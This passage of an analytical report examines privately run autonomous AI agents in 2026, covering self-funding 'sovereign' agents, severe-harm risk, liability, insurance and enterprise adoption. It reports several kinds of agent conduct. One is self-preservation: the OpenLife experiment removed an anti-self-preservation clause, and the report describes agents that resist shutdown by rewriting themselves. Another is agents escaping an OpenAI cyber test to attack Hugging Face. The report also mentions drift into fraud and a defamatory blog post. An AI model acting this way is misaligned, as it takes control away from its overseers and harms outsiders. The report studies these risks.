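Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, divide the path to such an agent into four levels:

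| Level | What the agent can do | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools while a person pays | The owner |
| 2 | Earn enough to cover its costs | The company that hosts it |
| 3 | Start copies of itself on other servers | Hosts, if they remove copies faster than new ones start |
| 4 | Also change its own methods and code when hosts or platforms block it | No single person or company |

An agent can reach level 2 only if its expected income at least covers what it spends on the model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues argue that all the necessary parts exist and that such agents are possible in the near term, though they accept that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. They also cite a test in which agents completed only 2.5% of realistic freelance jobs.

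The best-documented attempt is *OpenLife*, a research project in Japan that ran six agents built on OpenClaw for about twelve weeks (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026). Each agent had a budget, and an agent that used it up counted as dead. The researchers removed or reversed several of OpenClaw's defaults, including a clause against self-preservation. They report a first income from outside but don't claim to have created artificial life.

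One of the agents published its accounts as samiopenlife in a blog post, *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*. It earned the $50 from a single job in its second week, building a bot for a client. One writing platform then banned it, another suspended it, and every bid it made on a job market for agents failed. The spending figure is exactly 79 times the daily budget of $30, so it may be the limit rather than what the agent spent. But the $50 averages about 63 cents a day, little more than a third of even the $1.74 that the hosted open-weight model costs in the earlier example.

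The researchers could have ended the experiment at any time. They had provided the budget, opened the agents' accounts and repaired faults.

Sigil Wen released Automaton, an open-source agent, in February 2026. Wen calls it a "sovereign AI agent" that needs no human operator and stops existing if it can't pay. It is designed to buy servers and model access from Conway Cloud, Wen's service, which accepts stablecoins (cryptocurrency tied to a currency such as the dollar) and doesn't ask for identification. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with Wen, says thousands of agents were already running. Christopher wrote the next day that nobody had verified whether Conway Cloud worked at any meaningful scale.

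Reports from individual users are less impressive. *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real*, by the programmer vmxd, describes a user's 14-day run of an agent with the same advertised purpose as Automaton. The agent completed 276 goals, spent $39.26 and earned nothing. Many of the goals were tasks like drafting sales proposals that no customer had requested. *Surviving as an AI Agent*, by another agent, Fortune Cat, reports about $7.61 in credit after more than 230 hours on Conway Cloud, but a balance doesn't show whether the money came from customers or from the agent's owner.

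Whoever runs the servers can also shut these agents down. Wen has written about buying more machines for Conway Cloud, so he could presumably unplug them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) makes the general point that a wallet lets an agent spend without asking for approval, but an administrator can still shut down its server.

Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and wallet, became a "crypto millionaire", according to a BBC headline that Qu and colleagues cite. They count it as only a partial case, because agents like it mostly depend on issuing joke cryptocurrencies, whose value rests on speculation.

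vmxd's explanation for the $0 is that a wallet lets an agent spend but doesn't find it any customers. This seems right for honest work, but theft doesn't need customers. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) lists exploiting flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, among the uses of agents with wallets. Qu and colleagues likewise warn that an agent rewarded for income may drift into fraud if fraud pays better. The first agents to cover their costs reliably could therefore be among the harmful ones.

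Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to Wen's project because such agents lengthen the time before a human can correct what an AI has done. Qu and colleagues also consider whether developers would want agents they can't control. They argue that independence protects an agent's income from account bans, and that some people will release such an agent just to see what happens, as ChaosGPT's owner probably would have.

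### How much severe harm could private owners cause?

So far, the known harms from privately run agents are deleted emails, stolen passwords and a damaged reputation. People disagree about whether these agents could do something much worse, such as shutting down a hospital's computers.

Private owners have small budgets and older models, which is one reason to doubt it. In AISI's 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, although the simulated network had no defenders. GLM-5.2 was the best open model AISI had tested for cyber skills, and the models that fit on a gaming card are much weaker.

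But budget is a weaker limit than it sounds. A full run at AISI's simulated network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so someone who can buy a gaming card can afford many attempts. The lack of an off-switch also matters more when there are many owners, because a few with bad intentions are enough to do harm.

The two arguments concern different parts of the expected number of severe incidents, which is the number of owners, times the share who attempt one, times the chance that an attempt succeeds. In an invented example, a million people run agents, one in 10,000 tries to do severe harm, and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. That gives 100 attempts and 0.1 expected successes. If better models raise the success rate to one in 20, the expected number is five. The first argument can therefore be right today and wrong in a few years.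 Small budgets and lagging models keep the success rate down, but lagging models still improve, so the rate will probably rise unless defences improve as fast.

Whether they will is also disputed. Clem Delangue runs Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-weight models, so he has a commercial interest in openness. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Papadatos, a critic also quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster. He says a hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

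Papadatos seems to have the stronger argument for small organisations, which often install fixes late and have no security team to run a defensive model. For now, though, the most likely source of severe harm in this group is a skilled person who wants to cause it, rather than a hobbyist whose email assistant goes wrong. An open agent would help such a person to some extent, but they could do damage without one.

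The break-in at Hugging Face was probably the most serious agent incident disclosed in 2026, and no hobbyist was involved. OpenAI was testing the agents' cyber skills when they escaped the test and attacked Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Like a private owner's agent, these agents had no outside buyer who could have insisted on tighter limits beforehand.

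OpenAI had advantages that a private owner lacks, including a security staff and control over the servers, and it moved to contain the agents once it realised they were responsible. It also had far more capable models. If open models stay six or seven months behind in cyber capability, people may be able to download comparable models in early 2027, or later if the agents were using models that OpenAI hadn't released. Running 1,200 copies at once would still be too expensive for almost any private owner.

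## Do law and insurance reach a private owner?

When someone runs a model at home, no provider can control the agent, but its owner still has to obey the law. Owners have little self-interested reason to prevent harm to other people, and liability is the most direct way to make them pay for it. Liability works only if the law provides compensation for the kinds of harm that agents do, and if victims can collect it.

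### Claims against the owner

Negligence is the most general claim. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) summarises the state's civil code as holding people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". The rule makes no exception for hobbyists. A victim has to show that the owner owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused a loss that the law compensates.

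The friend whose medical news the email agent forwarded to the wrong address could argue that a careful owner would have made the agent ask before forwarding anything. The loss is harder to establish, because courts readily award damages for injuries and broken property but are much more reluctant when carelessness has caused only embarrassment or lost money. The gym member who lost a place on a waiting list would face the same difficulty.

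In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm", under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. Assembly Bill 316 introduced this rule, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The bill's author was thinking of companies, but the wording also stops a private owner from arguing that the agent acted on its own.

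The committee knew of no defendant who had won with this argument. It cited Air Canada as one that had tried. The airline told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay a passenger $812.02.

AB 316 leaves an owner with other defences, and victims still have to prove their whole case. The enacted text expressly allows evidence about whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm, and evidence that someone else was partly at fault. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, an industry group, had feared that the bill would exclude the first kind. If Andrew Bird had faced a claim in California, he could have argued that he had no reason to expect his agent to cancel a stranger's booking, and that the gym's supplier should have made this impossible. The first argument is weaker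 for later owners, because publicity about his case makes such behaviour easier to foresee.

Defamation fits the attack on Scott Shambaugh better than negligence does. In American law, it generally requires a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation, from a publisher who was at least careless about its truth. MJ Rathbun's owner told the agent to blog often and didn't read the posts first, which a court might well consider careless. But Shambaugh told the Casualty Actuarial Society that he didn't think the post was libelous, because the untrue parts weren't seriously damaging and some of the damaging parts were technically true. He probably couldn't have sued GitHub instead, since a federal law, Section 230, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post.

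Someone in his position in Europe might do better under data-protection law. That law exempts purely personal and household activity, but the EU's Court of Justice held in the *Lindqvist* case (2003) that publishing people's details on an open website falls outside the exemption. An owner whose agent researches a stranger and posts the results may have the same data-protection duties as an organisation.

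Computer-misuse law mostly concerns deliberate acts. The basic offence in Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires a person to intend to gain access and know they have no authority to do so. The main American statute likewise requires intentional access without authorisation. Bird's case would fall under Australian law, but it shows the problem with such rules, because by his account he learned about the cancellation only afterwards. An owner who learned the same thing and then told the agent to do it again would have much less of an excuse.

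### Claims against the people who write the software

Free software usually comes with a disclaimer. The MIT licence, one of the most widely used, supplies a program "as is" and excludes liability for damage it causes. This may stop an owner from suing the author, but it has less force against someone like Shambaugh, who never accepted a licence. He would still have to show that the framework's author owed him a duty of care, and that the software, rather than the owner's instructions, caused the attack.

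For commercial products, EU law overrides such disclaimers. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective software even if they weren't careless, and they can't exclude this liability by contract. A commercial seller also couldn't rely on security notices like those in OpenClaw's installer, because warnings don't make a defective product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

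However, the Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Putting code in a public repository doesn't by itself count as commercial, and neither, in principle, does supply by a non-profit organisation. Supply does count as commercial if the supplier charges a price or collects personal data for any purpose other than improving the software's security or compatibility.

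OpenClaw, which a foundation now gives away, is therefore probably outside the Directive. Hermes Agent is a harder case, because Nous Research gives away the framework but sells subscriptions to models that run in it. A company that rents out hosted copies of OpenClaw is clearly engaged in commerce and would be liable for defects in the free code in its product. An owner who rewrites the code at home doesn't become a manufacturer, because becoming one also requires commercial activity.

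Even a commercial seller would escape liability for most of the harm that private agents are known to have done to outsiders. The Directive compensates only certain kinds of damage:

| What a defective commercial agent does | Compensation under the Directive |
|---|---|
| Deletes someone's private photos for good | Yes, including the cost of restoring them |
| Deletes a freelancer's client files | No, because people use the data for work |
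| Reveals a friend's medical news | No, because a breach of privacy isn't enough |
| Cancels a stranger's gym booking | No, because any loss is purely financial |
| Publishes an insulting blog post | Only if it causes a medically recognised psychological injury |

Victims may still have claims under other laws, but those usually require them to prove fault.

The new rules cover products that first reach the market from 9 December 2026, a day earlier than the original text said, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Each of the 27 member states has to pass its own version. By Reed Smith's count in August, three had done so and twelve had drafts. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Ireland hadn't published a draft as of 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability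 Directive* (2026).

Britain may also start treating software and AI systems as products. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, has proposed the change. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the government will wait for the final report, due in late 2027, before deciding whether to legislate.

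The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also aims to prevent security flaws. Manufacturers have had to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026, and most of their other duties start on 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The European Commission says that free software falls outside the Act if its makers don't earn money from it. Volunteers who contribute code to someone else's free project have no duties under the Act.

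The Act has a lighter regime for "stewards", organisations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting, but they don't face administrative fines. The OpenClaw Foundation could be a steward, since businesses also use the program. Peter Steinberger couldn't have been one when he ran the project alone, because a steward must be a legal person such as a company or foundation. These duties might speed up fixes for flaws like those that exposed OpenClaw's control panels, but they have little bearing on an agent that insults somebody while its software works as designed.

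### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates "providers", who develop AI systems, and "deployers", who use them. The European Commission explains that the Act has no separate category for agents, but that its general rules apply to them. A private owner mostly escapes the rules for deployers, because the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* excludes anyone who uses a system in "a personal non-professional activity". The amended text that the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) published in July keeps a similar exclusion.

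The freelance bookkeeper doesn't qualify for the exclusion because she uses her agent for work. A hobbyist can lose it too. According to the law firm William Fry, the Commission interprets the exclusion narrowly in its guidelines. The guidelines' example is a person who shares a deepfake of a local politician on social media to criticise a decision. The post could influence public debate, so the exclusion doesn't apply and the person has to disclose that the image is artificial. A hobbyist whose agent comments publicly on politics could be in a similar position. Using an agent to sort one's own mail is much more clearly private.

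The Act also excludes AI systems released under free and open-source licences, with exceptions for high-risk systems, prohibited practices and the transparency duties in Article 50. The transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). One requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and DLA Piper (2026) lists agents among the systems it covers. An open licence alone therefore doesn't exempt a framework's developer from this duty. But an owner can remove the AI notice from open code, and the Act doesn't require them to restore it if their use is purely personal.

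Companies that provide general-purpose models have more duties. They must document certain information about their models, although the European Commission notes an exemption for open-source ones. *Open Source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, points out that providers of open models still have copyright duties and must summarise their training data. The most capable models can count as posing "systemic risk", partly because of their autonomy and use of tools. Their providers must then manage risks, including those from the models' use in agents.

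| Who | Main duties in the EU |
|---|---|
| Hobbyist with a purely private agent | No deployer duties under the AI Act; ordinary liability under national law |
| Volunteer who contributes code to a free framework | None under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| Foundation that supports a free framework | Possibly a steward's duties, without administrative fines |
| Company that rents out a hosted agent | Liability for defects; telling people that they are dealing with AI |
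| Company that provides a general-purpose model | Documentation, copyright and training-data duties; risk management for the most capable models |

So the model provider has to consider in advance how agents might use its model, but none of these rules requires it to check whether a particular owner reads what their agent publishes.

### From a claim to a payment

A victim with a good claim still has to find the owner. Shambaugh told the Casualty Actuarial Society that he would have needed a subpoena to GitHub for an email address, then another to Google, and perhaps more after that. American courts also protect anonymous writers. In *Krinsky v. Doe 6* (2008), a California appeals court held that people who want to unmask a critic must first produce evidence for each element of libel. Shambaugh might not have met that requirement, since he didn't consider the post libelous.

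Proving fault is difficult because the owner usually has the best evidence. OpenClaw can delete its session history, and an agent may have rewritten its instructions since the incident. A model provider might have a record of what it sent and received, but an owner who runs a local model can be the only person with any record. The strongest evidence against Rathbun's owner came from the owner's own statement, which a more cautious owner would not have made.

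Recent EU reforms make it easier to prove claims against companies. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. A&O Shearman says Germany's act also lets courts demand evidence from third parties, including software and service providers. But a victim who sues a hobbyist for carelessness can't use these rules.

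In 2022 the European Commission proposed making such fault-based claims easier to prove, but it later withdrew the proposal. Courts could have presumed in some cases that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. Against a private user, the presumption would have applied only if the user had materially interfered with how the system operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when required and able to. Someone who rewrote their agent's rules might have met that test. Members of the European Parliament were split in October 2026 over whether to revive AI liability rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

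Italy has acted on its own to help people harmed by AI systems. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that gives them access to evidence, a presumption of causation that the defendant can rebut, and the right to claim directly from a liability insurer. If courts apply these rules to private owners, Italian victims will find it considerably easier to get compensation than most victims elsewhere.

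An owner may also have too little money to pay. Suppose a victim loses $20,000, has a 50% chance of finding the owner and then a 50% chance of proving fault, and on average collects half of what a court awards. The claim is worth

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × $20,000 = $2,500

before legal costs, so few lawyers would take it. Even if tracing were certain, the owner would expect to pay only a quarter of the victim's loss, which is less than the 27.5% that made care worthwhile in the earlier example.

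California's attorney general faced none of these problems when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face had reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions, and that OpenAI had published its own account of the attack. OpenAI can also afford to pay. The state alleges that the company created a public nuisance and broke the Unfair Competition Law, and seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. No court has tested the allegations. The Unfair Competition Law covers business conduct, so the state would need another basis to sue a hobbyist.

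### Could agents carry identification?

To solve the tracing problem, Shambaugh proposes making agents identifiable and their owners traceable. The United States already has a similar rule for hobby drones, which can also hurt bystanders. Owners must register most drones heavier than 250 grams so that the authorities can trace each one to a person.

A scheme for agents wouldn't have to publish anyone's name. It could work like this:

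1. The owner proves their identity to an issuer, such as a model provider or a public registry.
2. The issuer gives the agent a digital credential that contains a code but no name.
3. A website checks the credential before it lets the agent post or make a booking.
4. If the agent harms someone, the victim reports the code, and a court can order the issuer to reveal the owner.

Shambaugh could then have skipped the chain of subpoenas, though he would still have had to persuade a court that he had a claim.

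Thieves might want the issuer's list of names, and a government could misuse it to identify critics who write with an agent's help. Someone who took over one of the many exposed OpenClaw agents could also use its stolen credentials to act under its owner's identity, and the owner would then have to show that somebody else was responsible.

Enforcement is weakest at the third step. An owner can remove the credential from open code and have the agent pose as a person, which works on any site that admits people without a credential. The site could require credentials from everyone, but then people would lose their anonymity because of other people's agents. Owners could also evade a registration law, since nobody inspects private computers for agents.

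Owners might identify their agents voluntarily if they got something in return. A booking service could offer registered agents a reliable connection built for software, and GitHub could let them submit more changes. A site that bans agents outright gives owners a reason to hide them. I think identification is most promising for services like these, where an honest owner wants access and the operator can withdraw it. It would help much less with an owner who expects to cause trouble.

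### What home insurance pays for

Insurance could solve the problem of owners who can't pay. A standard American homeowner's policy includes personal liability cover for accidents that injure other people or damage their property. The usual wording limits property damage to tangible property. In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), a federal appeals court decided that similar words in a company's policy didn't cover damage to software and data. The typical terms suggest the following results:

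| What the agent does | Would a standard policy pay? |
|---|---|
| Turns off the heating in a neighbour's house that the owner is looking after, and the pipes burst | Probably, if the owner didn't intend or expect it |
| Deletes a friend's files | Probably not, because data aren't tangible |
| Publishes a defamatory post | Only if the owner has bought extra cover for libel |
| Cancels a stranger's gym booking | No, because nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged |
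| Sends a bookkeeper's client records to the wrong person | No, because home policies generally exclude business activities |

The policy would therefore cover burst pipes, which no agent is known to have caused, but little of the harm that private agents have done to outsiders. Its business exclusion could also apply to an owner whose agent takes paid jobs.

Policies exclude harm that the insured person expected or intended. An agent isn't an insured person, so its intent alone shouldn't trigger the exclusion. The case is harder when an owner knows that the agent has misbehaved before and leaves it running. An insurer could argue that the owner expected it to happen again, and the owner could reply that they were only careless. Policy terms written for ordinary household accidents don't settle that dispute.

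In California, an owner can't defend themselves against a victim's claim by saying that the agent acted autonomously, but that autonomy may help them get insurance coverage. If they neither ordered nor expected what the agent did, it may count as an insurable accident.

Standard exclusions for generative AI became available to American insurers in January 2026, but they were written for businesses' general liability policies and don't change homeowners' policies. A homeowner's policy that doesn't mention AI may provide "silent coverage" for harm caused by an AI agent, as many business policies do. The insurer could add its own exclusion at renewal.

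When a home policy does pay, it helps the victim but may not make the owner more careful. An insurer that never asks about agents charges the same premium whether the owner reads all of the agent's messages or none, so it does nothing to offset the moral hazard that Trout describes.

A law could require agent owners to buy liability insurance, as most countries require of drivers. Insurers would then have a reason to ask how people run their agents. But an uninsured agent would be as hard to find as an unregistered one, whereas police can check a car's number plate. Insuring agents is also a chicken-and-egg problem, Shambaugh told the Casualty Actuarial Society, because actuaries can't easily price the risk until the law settles who is responsible. He advised insurers to push for such rules.

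### Government warnings

Governments have so far mainly warned people about open agents. Zheng and colleagues report that China's national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT/CC, issued an alert about serious security risks in OpenClaw. Australia's cyber agency later led authorities in other countries in issuing joint guidance that classed autonomous agent frameworks as critical attack vectors for 2026.

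A warning doesn't make it illegal to run an agent at home, so a private owner faces no penalty for ignoring it, and may never have seen it. Governments can forbid their own staff to install an agent on an office computer, but that rule doesn't cover an employee's laptop at home.

A victim could still use the official warnings in a lawsuit as evidence that the danger was publicly known, because "ordinary care" depends partly on what a sensible person would have known. An owner who left an agent's control panel open to the internet in late 2026 would find it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable than someone who did the same in January of that year.

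## Do hobbyist agents change what companies build and buy?

Employers can forbid private agents on office computers, but in early 2026 some employees installed OpenClaw before their employers had a rule about it. Those companies then had to decide how to handle software they had never chosen, and suppliers saw a chance to sell them a safer version.

### Private agents at work

By early February 2026, about ten weeks after OpenClaw's release, Token Security (2026) reported that 22% of its customers had employees actively using the program. Token sells protection against this kind of unapproved software. Its customers aren't a random sample of companies, but the figure is still fair evidence that OpenClaw had reached many workplaces.

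Some people who repeated the figure changed what it meant. American Banker's *OpenClaw AI creates shadow IT risks for banks* gives it as "up to 22%" of customer environments, which is close to the original. Business of Tech (2026) reported it as nearly a quarter of the employees at those customers. Suppose Token had 100 customers with 1,000 employees each, and found one OpenClaw user at each of 22 customers. Then 22% of its customers would have employees using OpenClaw, but only 0.022% of the employees would be using it.

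Broader figures mostly concern other kinds of AI. *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools* (Hale, 2026) reports a survey by the software company PagerDuty in which two-thirds of workers used AI tools their employer hadn't approved. That would include someone who pastes a letter into a chatbot. SC Media reports data from the security vendor Reco showing that 80% of the AI tools at Reco's customers had no oversight from the IT department. Reco counted tools, including browser extensions, so many of that 80% could have had only one or two users. Neither figure shows what share of employees run a private agent at work.

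By November, employees could also build agents in software their company already used. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it* (2026) reports data from Nudge Security, another vendor, on its customers' systems. Among organisations with at least one agent, the median had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. The agents commonly ran on products such as Atlassian's Rovo, Zapier and ChatGPT. Nudge's technology chief said that everyday work tools were turning into agent platforms "whether or not anyone decided they should be".

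An agent can therefore enter a company after procurement has finished. An employee at the accounting firm might use a new feature in a project tracker, which the firm approved years ago, to build an agent that reads clients' mail. Nudge found that such agents often work through their creator's login, so the company's log attributes their actions to the employee. The firm's auditor couldn't tell from that log whether the employee or the agent had sent a particular email.

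### Bans, and what security teams did next

Three large South Korean technology companies, Naver, Kakao and Danggeun, banned OpenClaw in early February, according to the OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026). That page is an AI-generated summary, and it contradicts itself about the reason, first mentioning incidents of data exposure and then saying that the news report described no actual harm. The security company Adversa AI says Meta and Google also banned OpenClaw, but it sells advice on the subject and its claim needs better confirmation. Palazzolo's *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use* reports that Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies warned employees not to install OpenClaw on office devices.

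Rich Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, said in an article reposted on longform.social that security chiefs should prohibit OpenClaw because "There is no security model." He also said he was looking forward to trying it himself that weekend. These positions are consistent, since at home he would be risking his own files, but they show that the same person can reject an agent for company use and still want it for personal use.

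A ban is hard to enforce without knowing who has the software. CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* advertises tools that find it on company machines. Those tools would miss an agent on an employee's Mac mini at home, even if the employee had connected it to a work mailbox. The company could still find the connection in its mail system's list of authorised apps and revoke it. Nudge says such permissions often outlast the employee's use of the app, so someone has to check the list.

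By June, at least some of the advice had softened. Assured (2026) told security teams to find out where OpenClaw was running, and then to approve it, build limits around it or refuse it. It advised teams that allowed OpenClaw to give it narrow, short-lived permissions, run it in a container and forbid downloads from ClawHub, the marketplace where researchers had found many malicious skills. TechRepublic's *OpenClaw, the Fastest-Adopted Software Ever, Is Also a Security Blind Spot* describes this as the usual course for unapproved software, which companies notice, evaluate and then accept or block within weeks or months. It is unclear how many companies followed these steps with OpenClaw, or how many accepted it.

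### Versions for companies

Companies that wanted to use these agents soon had several suppliers. Nous Research, which makes Hermes Agent, has raised $90 million and plans to charge companies for hosting, security and support. The agent itself is free, so customers would be paying for these services, which is roughly what companies would want if the market-constraint argument is right. But the funding only shows that investors think companies will buy the services, and the investors may be wrong.

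Nvidia announced NemoClaw, its sandboxed way of running OpenClaw, on 16 March 2026. VentureBeat's *Nvidia lets its claws out* explains that a company's administrator sets the sandbox's limits, including which cloud services an agent may call. *NemoClaw lets NVIDIA join the AI Agent race* (Ríos, 2026) reports that NemoClaw also intercepts each request to a model and sends it to the provider the administrator has configured. An employee's agent therefore can't quietly send company data to a different provider.

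At launch, NemoClaw was "alpha" software, not ready for production use, according to the fan site Clawspiral's *NVIDIA Announces NemoClaw Stack for the OpenClaw Community* (2026). NVIDIA has since added support for Hermes, and its product page lists tools for analysing traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. The OpenClaw Foundation says that Siemens and several other industrial companies are building "autonomous AI engineers" on NemoClaw that cut chip verification and simulation from weeks to hours. The foundation is promoting a partner's product, so the time saving needs independent evidence.

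Microsoft's version is Scout, which OpenClaw's announcement of its foundation describes as a set of always-on agents that use OpenClaw's technology, with added security controls and "their own identity". A separate identity addresses the problem Nudge found, because anyone reading the log can then tell which actions were the agent's.

It is harder to establish whether buyers asked for these controls. Nvidia and Microsoft present them as what companies need, but a seller would say that in any case. The available evidence varies by product:

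| Version | What it adds | Who wanted it, on the available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| NemoClaw | Limits on files, networks and cloud services; tools for analysing traces | Companies, according to Nvidia |
| Microsoft Scout | A separate identity for the agent; company security controls | Companies, according to Microsoft |
| OpenClaw's own work with business partners | Better audit records, identity limits and handling of passwords | Atlassian and other partners pushed for it |
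| United Nations University's deployment | Staff login, audit trails and network isolation | The university built it itself |
| OpenClaw 2.0 | Shared sessions, in which colleagues can join or take over an agent's work | OpenClaw's own developers |

The third row is the best evidence for the market-constraint argument. The foundation says that Atlassian and other "enterprise partners" pressed for work on auditability, which, according to the argument, auditors and their clients want. This is close to a buyer refusing to pay without an audit trail, though the partners may be thinking of their own customers. The university's case, described in UNU's *From laptop to organization*, shows an organisation adding similar controls without waiting for a supplier.

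The shared sessions in the last row had a different origin. OpenClaw's developers write in their account of version 2.0 that they wanted to hand tasks to each other without losing the agent's context. The feature may improve supervision, since a second person can watch the work, but the team built it to get more work done. The developers also write that they are "not selling anything".

Companies that add controls may still set them incorrectly. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) studied OpenClaw's code as it stood in February. They found that it already had many permission rules, which could apply to the whole program, one agent, one session or one tool. It was hard to work out which rule took priority, so an administrator could write a valid rule that allowed something they hadn't intended. An automatic check might miss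 the mistake because the software would be following its policy exactly.

### OpenAI hires Steinberger

On 15 February 2026, Sam Altman announced that Peter Steinberger was joining OpenAI. OpenClaw would move to a foundation, which OpenAI would continue to support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). Steinberger explained on his blog, steipete, that he had spent the previous week talking to the major AI companies. He could see OpenClaw becoming a huge company, but he had already spent 13 years running a company and didn't want to do it again. He wanted to build an agent that "even my mum can use", which he thought would require more work on safety and access to the newest models.

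By the summer, the OpenClaw Foundation was an American non-profit with ten full-time staff. It describes itself as neutral ground for every AI company. Steinberger still makes the important decisions, especially the technical ones, while leading a team inside OpenAI called Claw Labs. OpenAI is also a major donor, though the University of Michigan has given more. OpenAI therefore has considerable informal influence over the project, even if it never uses that influence. If it did and users objected, the open licence would let them copy the code and continue separately, but without Steinberger and the foundation's staff.

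The hobbyists' project can also influence OpenAI. The foundation says Claw Labs works on "shared product improvements", but it doesn't name any OpenAI product that has changed as a result.

### Which products took ideas from OpenClaw?

Scout is the clearest case, because Microsoft uses OpenClaw's technology and contributes code back to it. Steinberger wrote OpenClaw because he was annoyed that it didn't exist, and within about half a year it became part of a product for large companies.

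For most other products, the only evidence of OpenClaw's influence is timing. Anthropic announced its background agent, Duet, in October 2026. The user-run OpenClaw Newsletter (2026) described a Perplexity launch in February as a competing version of OpenClaw, based on a social media post. Both came after OpenClaw became famous, but AI companies had been moving in this direction before it existed. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory in 2024 and released both scheduled tasks and its web-browsing agent, Operator, in January 2025. Anthropic might well have built something like Duet without OpenClaw. OpenClaw's popularity could still have brought the launch forward, and it gave every company free evidence that people would connect an agent to their mail and leave it running.

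Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research write that closed commercial agents are frequently "inspired by, or directly forked from" influential open-source projects. They test commercial products as part of their job, so their impression is some evidence, but they don't give a count. The two closed products in their paper can't show whether OpenClaw has had this influence, because they tested both in 2025 and OpenClaw came out only in late November of that year.

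The tests are more informative about whether company review produces safer agents. Both products had gone through stricter development and review than a typical open-source project, yet both had weaknesses similar to those of open agents. One development team told the testers that a user who assigned the agent a task had consented to "any and all actions" it then took. That product formally had human approval, but users gave it before anyone knew what the agent would do.

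### AutoGPT's turn to workflows

AutoGPT had already gone from hobby project to commercial product in a different way. Its company later built the AutoGPT Platform, where users make agents by connecting blocks that each perform one action. One block might read a new email, the next summarise it and a third post the summary to a chat. The user decides most of the steps in advance, whereas the original program let the model choose every step. The company kept the original under the name AutoGPT Classic.

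Hobbyists had produced an agent that chose its own actions, and a company with investors to repay turned it into something closer to the accounting firm's list of permitted actions. Customers' need for audits may have prompted the change, but the company could have made it even if they cared nothing about audits. The original agent didn't work well, and an agent that loses track of its task is more useful when its steps are fixed in advance.

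AutoGPT may have turned to workflows because models were unreliable or because companies wanted predictability. The products of 2026 help separate these explanations, because models had become much better at choosing their own steps by then. If companies mainly wanted predictability, suppliers would probably have turned OpenClaw into workflow blocks too. NemoClaw instead limits what OpenClaw can reach but leaves its loop intact, so the model still decides what to do next. This suggests that unreliability explains a good part of AutoGPT's turn to workflows, though comparing two projects can't show how large a part.

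### Does the market tame agents or follow them?

One reading of these events is that hobbyists invent agents without limits and the market adds limits before companies use them. The other is that hobbyists prove people want agents to act alone, and developers respond by selling more autonomy. Armstrong, in *Openclaw just showed how fast your workforce can outrun your controls*, takes roughly the second view. He writes that OpenClaw shows that when "procurement, compliance and policy are not in the room", people choose software that acts and keeps working when nobody is watching.

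The two readings agree about much of what happened in the first year. Both allow for bans, and both allow for sandboxes. They differ more about what comes afterwards:

| | If the market tames agents | If hobbyists pull developers along |
|---|---|---|
| Access to files and accounts | Stays narrow | Widens as customers ask for more |
| Time the agent works unattended | Stays short, with regular checkpoints | Grows |
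| Approval of individual actions | Survives as models improve | Disappears once mistakes are tolerable |
| Uncontrolled versions | Remain a hobby | Show what the next commercial product will do |

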